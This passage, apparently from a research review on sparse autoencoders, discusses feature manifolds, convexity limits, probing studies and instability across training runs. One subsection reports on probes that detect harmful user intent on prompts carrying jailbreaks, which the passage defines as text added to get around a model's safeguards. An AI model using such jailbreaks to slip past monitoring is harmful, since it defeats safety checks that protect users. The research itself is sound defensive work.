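If finer tiling always lowers the loss a little, a growing autoencoder may keep tiling common manifolds instead of learning rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat this as an allocation problem. Let $p_i$ be the frequency of the network's $i$-th most common property, and $L_i(n)$ the loss on that property when $n$ features cover it. The autoencoder divides its $N$ features among the properties to minimise

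$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N .$$

They assume that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each property falls like $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of properties that get at least one feature grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, this number grows only like

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, an autoencoder with ten times as many features learns only about five times as many properties. A single manifold can be enough to cause this shortfall. In a simulation where the most common property was a manifold and every other property needed one feature, an autoencoder with 100 million features learned only 3 million properties.

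Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifold. When Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on a circle of fixed radius, the loss kept falling until dozens of features covered the circle. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, adding features kept lowering the loss up to at least 10,000 features. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two features per dimension. JumpReLU autoencoders behaved the same way.

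The likely explanation is that a ReLU feature is active on a half-space. If it is active on any points 0.5 from the centre, its boundary must be less than 0.5 from the centre, so at a distance of 2 it is active on an arc of at least 151 degrees. A ReLU feature therefore cannot cover just a narrow arc at every distance. A Top-K feature without biases can, but Michaud and colleagues' toy experiments did not include Top-K. Since the radius of the weekday circle varies in GPT-2, this result is the best reason to doubt that manifolds use up real ReLU dictionaries.

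Direct estimates of $\alpha$ for real networks are inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues sorted the features of two autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B by how often they fire, and found that frequency falls as rank to the power −0.57 in one and −0.74 in the other. They take this to suggest an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measured exponents would make $\alpha$ negative and the problem would not arise. Feature frequencies may differ from the frequencies of the underlying properties, since splitting and absorption change how often features fire. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. This whole range is above the $\beta$ of about 0.05 that Michaud and colleagues measured for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

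They also looked for tiling directly by measuring the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its nearest neighbour. Few features in the Gemma autoencoders had a near-duplicate. Some of these autoencoders had between 10 and 100 features with a similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, the neighbours never fired. An autoencoder for Inception-v1, an image network, had many more close pairs, which may be tiles or accidental duplicates.

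The Gemma result is evidence against very fine tiling but not against coarser tiling. If 32 features are spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but with 12 features the similarity falls to 0.87. An autoencoder could therefore divide many manifolds into a dozen pieces each without producing near-duplicates.

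## Whether geometry explains the shortfalls of trained autoencoders

An autoencoder can fail to match a concept because no convex region fits it, or because training put the boundaries in the wrong places. Comparing the autoencoder with a linear classifier can often distinguish these cases, because the classifier separates a concept from everything else with a flat boundary, as a ReLU feature does. If the classifier identifies a concept accurately and the autoencoder's features do not, a suitable feature was possible but training did not produce it. The best-known failures on labelled concepts are mostly of this kind, so convexity does not explain them.

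### Clusters in two dimensions

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and Top-K autoencoders on eight separate clusters in the plane, with 10,000 points in each. For each cluster, they ranked the features by individual F1 score and then, for every permitted $N$, tested the region where the top $N$ features were all active.

Geometry explains why the best single ReLU feature reached an F1 of only 0.405 on the surrounded cluster described earlier, but not why a group of seven features reached only 0.887. The clusters do not overlap, so if the surrounded cluster is convex, some group of features could separate it perfectly.

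The dictionaries lacked the right boundaries, so the selection method is not the main reason for the shortfall either. The dictionary had 16 features and only 65,535 possible groups, few enough for a computer to try them all. When Zhang and colleagues tried every group in their smaller dictionaries, the best F1 was only slightly higher than with their ranking method, although the best groups were smaller. The reported scores are the best of ten training runs, and the random seed could change them substantially, so typical dictionaries were worse still.

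On the second dataset, which had 12 partly overlapping clusters, trained ReLU features did worse than the half-spaces that Zhang and colleagues placed themselves. The size of the gap depended on how much of the weight lay on unseen points, which belong to none of the concepts:

| Weight on unseen points | Error of constructed half-spaces | Error of best trained features |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0142 | 0.0235 |
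| 20% | 0.0122 | 0.0240 |
| 80% | 0.0033 | 0.0089 |

Non-convexity accounts for at most 60% of the trained error in the first row and 37% in the last. Its true share may be lower, because Zhang and colleagues calculated the constructed values, which they call the irreducible error, by fitting an ellipse to each concept, and another convex shape might fit better. The trained error stopped falling after three or four features, so larger groups would not have closed the gap.

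Overlap also led to wrong labels. For some concepts, the region where all the features covering the concept were active also contained another whole concept. Zhang and colleagues labelled the ReLU group they had selected for each of these concepts with the concept it matched best, and the label was wrong 83% of the time. It was wrong 2.5% of the time for concepts that lay inside another concept's region but whose own region contained no other whole concept.

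### Photographs and reviews

For the ten Imagenette classes and five Yelp star ratings, Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries with 2 to 128 times as many features as the activation vectors have dimensions, or 1,536 to 98,304 features for photographs. They used the same ranking method and tested groups of up to 20 features.

With ReLU autoencoders, a group of features scored best for 13 of the 15 concepts. This gives the geometric account less support than it seems to, because each concept's best single feature was compared with up to 19 larger groups. When Top-K autoencoders are included, a single feature scored best for 12 of the 15.

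The best group size also depended on how many features were active per input. In very sparse autoencoders, F1 usually fell as soon as the ranking added a second feature, because the features covered different parts of the concept and their overlap missed many examples. At intermediate sparsity, F1 rose and then fell. In dense autoencoders, where features were broad and often active together, F1 rose slowly. Averaged over concepts, the rank correlation between L0 and the best group size was between 0.76 and 0.82. A concept's shape is the same in all these autoencoders, so the number of features it needs in one dictionary is a poor measure of its geometry.

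A linear classifier is a more informative comparison. On Imagenette, a linear support vector machine reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best groups of features reached 0.752 in ReLU autoencoders and 0.897 in Top-K autoencoders.

Zhang and colleagues warn that the classifier had more supervision than the autoencoders. It learned its boundary from the labels, whereas the autoencoders learned their features without labels and used labels only to select a group. Zhang and colleagues also scored the classifier on the images it was fitted to. Both points matter for deciding which method is more useful, but less for deciding whether a suitable half-space exists, because the classifier's boundary defines one. The classifier's high score is not just an effect of having many dimensions, since there are more than 10,000 images and only 768 dimensions. A ReLU feature with the same boundary would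 have an F1 of 0.998, so non-convexity cannot explain a score of 0.752.

The tench gives the clearest evidence that training is responsible. A linear classifier that separates it from the other classes misclassifies only about one image in 100,000. (This is an error rate on the fitted data, so in practice it means almost no mistakes.) Zhang and colleagues trained some autoencoders on all ten classes and others without the tench photographs, then looked for tench features in both:

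| Autoencoder | Best F1, trained with tench | Best F1, trained without tench |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Top-K | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Only the autoencoder's training data changed between the two cases. The image network was the same, so the tench photographs had the same activation vectors and convex hull. Without tench in the training data, the best ReLU group had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of 0.61, so it was mostly right when active but missed many tench. The errors for the other nine classes changed by at most 0.012.

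The Yelp results are harder to interpret. The best groups had an error of 0.170, while a group that was never active would have an average error of 0.2, because each sentence has exactly one of the five ratings. The features therefore describe the ratings poorly, but linear classifiers also make errors on them, so the failure could come from the noisy labels, training or the shape of the concepts. The evidence also covers only 15 labels, including ten Imagenette classes that the dataset's creators chose because they are easy to classify.

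### Probes on 113 datasets

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on autoencoder features than on the original activation vectors, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The main tests used Gemma-2-9B and public JumpReLU autoencoders.

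For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 features whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. The baselines were five methods applied to the activation vectors: logistic regression, logistic regression after reducing the number of dimensions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored all the probes by AUC, the probability that a positive example gets a higher score than a negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

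Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each task on validation data and then measured it on test data, because picking the best of many autoencoder probes by their test results would have exaggerated the probes' value. They did this once with only the baselines available and once with the autoencoder probes added. With plentiful, balanced data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance was slightly lower than with the baselines alone. Adding autoencoder probes also brought no average improvement with as few as two training examples, with unbalanced classes or with randomly flipped labels.

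Autoencoder probes that used each feature's maximum activation over the whole prompt beat the last-token baselines on 19.6% of 60 tasks, up from 2.2% with features from the last token only. This fell to 8.7% when the baselines could also combine information from several tokens. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, describes this as a repeated pattern, in which promising results for autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

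The convexity limit does not apply directly to these probes, because they use weighted sums of features, which can pick out non-convex sets. Where logistic regression on the raw vectors is more accurate, it identifies the concept with a single linear score, which a ReLU feature could also use.

A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. The feature seems narrower than its label, as in feature splitting. The example does not show whether the wider concept, living rooms in any language, is convex.

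If convexity were the main obstacle, autoencoders without that constraint should perform better. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types, including ReLU, gated, JumpReLU and Top-K. Newer types did slightly better with plentiful data, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the geometric explanation, because the types differ in more than the shape of the regions where their features activate.

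A single feature did well in one case, detecting ungrammatical sentences. Its output often differed from the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict differed from about 25% of the labels. On the mislabelled sentences, the feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. The feature was learned without labels, so it could not copy their mistakes. But logistic regression also revealed many of the mislabelled sentences, so finding the problem did not require an autoencoder.

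Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probing is only a proxy for usefulness. Even a dictionary of the network's true features might give little advantage over an ordinary linear probe.

### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on detecting when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. They had expected probes built from a few autoencoder features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

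They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with different jailbreaks (text added to get around a model's safeguards). Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training prompts and about 0.999 on the test prompts.

The best single features did much worse and could not fit even the training prompts. A probe using about 20 features fit the training prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

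An AUC of 1.0 means that some flat boundary separates the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly. Taking the highest score over all tokens in the prompt generally worked best, but using only one token at the end of the user's message worked about as well, so a half-space in a single layer is enough to separate them. As with the tench, non-convexity cannot explain why the features failed.

The autoencoder also lost relevant information, which no grouping of its features can recover. Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructed vectors, which use every active feature rather than a selected few. Compared with probes on the original vectors, the AUC was lower by 0.0009 on the training prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. After training on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

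Smith and colleagues consider several possible causes of the shortfall. The autoencoder may learn the relevant basic concepts badly or miss some of them. It may represent accidental patterns as well as meaningful ones, in which case training a sparse probe would not favor the meaningful ones. Or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not give it a short description.

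A concept can be linearly separable and still be hard to build from a few features. Suppose the direction that separates it is an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular feature directions. Any mixture of 20 of them has a cosine similarity of at most 0.45 with that direction. Adding one feature along the full direction would solve the problem, but the autoencoder is trained for reconstruction and sparsity, so it may not learn such a feature. In this example, the obstacle is the choice of dictionary, even though every concept has a flat boundary.

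The team reduced its work on autoencoders because of these results and similar ones from other groups, but still found them useful for checking data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, which showed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this pattern before the main tests, which probably helped the linear probe too.

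### Different features from different runs

If an autoencoder finds the concepts a network uses, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared across seeds. They found similar instability in three language models, and suggested treating the learned features as a useful way to divide up activation space rather than a list of the model's true features.

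Convexity does not predict that training runs will learn different dictionaries, because a limit on which regions can exist does not determine which of the possible dictionaries a run will produce. ReLU autoencoders, which the limit constrains most, were also more stable across runs than Top-K autoencoders at the same sparsity.

Bhalla and colleagues offer a different geometric explanation, in which separate runs divide the same curved shape differently. This explanation works only if the features are widely spaced. Suppose two runs each cover a circle with three features 120 degrees apart. If the two sets are offset by 60 degrees, no feature has a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5. With 12 evenly spaced features per run, every feature has a counterpart within 15 degrees, a similarity of at least about 0.97, so the dictionaries would look stable. On surfaces with more dimensions, the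 same number of features leaves wider gaps, so the runs can differ more.

Later work supports part of this account. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in a new run. In synthetic data, when a true feature occupied several dimensions, different runs recovered the same subspace but divided it into different features. In real models, stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect on their own and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Counts that weight every feature equally, such as the 30% figure, therefore probably overstate how much useful content changes between runs.

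Peng and colleagues found that autoencoders for text-embedding models agree more than usual accounts of instability suggest. Across pairs of autoencoders trained on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of features matched. With principal component analysis, an older method for finding important directions, the figure was mostly 0% and at most 15%. They attribute the shared features to concepts common in both collections. These percentages are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and the source of variation differ.

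### Are trained features better than random ones?

A good score may come from having many features to choose from rather than from training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, tests this by fixing either the encoder or the decoder at random values and training the rest. In probes that used five features, these baselines scored only 3 to 8% lower than fully trained autoencoders. Another version, which let the decoder directions move slightly from their random starting points, reconstructed about as well as a fully trained ReLU autoencoder, and sometimes better.

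The two baselines test different parts of the geometry. Training can still set the boundaries of the activation regions when the decoder is fixed, because those regions depend only on the encoder. If the encoder is fixed instead, the orientation of every boundary is random. If features with random boundaries predict a concept nearly as well as trained features do, a good probe score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned that concept's region.

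Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on synthetic data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This result directly shows that the autoencoders failed to find the right dictionary, but it may not carry over to real networks, whose true features are unknown.

Random baselines, like the one Klotz and colleagues subtracted in their tests on images, would be useful for conjunctions too.

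### How much can curved concepts explain?

Bhalla and colleagues argue that many negative results come from reading features as separate directions when the network arranges concepts along curves and surfaces. They apply this argument to steering and automated descriptions as well as instability. Steering a model with one feature may fail because it pushes the activation vector off the curve. Automated descriptions may fail because one feature covers only a piece of the concept, and that piece makes little sense without the others.

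These explanations are separate from the convexity limit. Single-direction readings can fail on a curve even when a half-space contains the whole curve and excludes everything else. For example, the weekdays could lie on a circle at the base of a cone, with all non-weekday inputs at the tip.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, provide mixed evidence on steering. They removed each feature in many contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores for the next token in Gemma-2-2B changed. Few features had one consistent effect. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few dimensions, which fits the idea that several directions belong together. Features linked to operations such as copying mostly had scattered effects. The natural explanation is that the result of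 copying depends on the prompt's contents, so neither the shape of a feature's activation region nor a curve in the layer is needed to explain the scatter.

Curvature also does not explain the failures on harmful intent or Imagenette, where one linear score was enough. In Bhalla and colleagues' own tests, autoencoders spread curved concepts over more features than the shapes required. Three ReLU features can reconstruct a whole circle, so training and sparsity contribute to the shortfall even when the concept is curved.

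The studies with labelled concepts have mostly compared autoencoders with successful linear probes, so they are poorly suited to revealing an effect of convexity. A better test would use a concept that a nonlinear classifier identifies reliably on new data but that cannot be identified by a linear classifier or a small group of well-placed half-spaces. The surrounded clusters meet the first condition but not the second, because a small group of half-spaces can isolate them.

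### Known and unknown concepts

*Position* accepts the negative results but argues that they come from testing autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. In probing and steering, the researcher starts with a concept and asks the autoencoder to detect or change it. A supervised method can learn that concept directly from labels. Autoencoders should be more useful when the researcher is looking for unknown concepts, such as unsuspected patterns in medical records that predict an illness or biases that influence a model's output.

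Both negative studies give this view some support, because features helped the researchers notice problems in their data that they had not been looking for. But Kantamneni and colleagues also found the same kinds of problem by running a linear probe over a large body of text and reading the highest-scoring examples. They did this after finding the problems with the autoencoder, so it is hard to say which method would have revealed them first.

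The convexity limit matters more for discovery than for probing. Without a label, nobody can rank features by F1 or check which conjunction fits, so the stricter one-feature condition applies. A concept that needs seven boundaries may be present in the dictionary as seven features, each active on large amounts of unrelated data, and someone who inspects them separately could reasonably dismiss them all.
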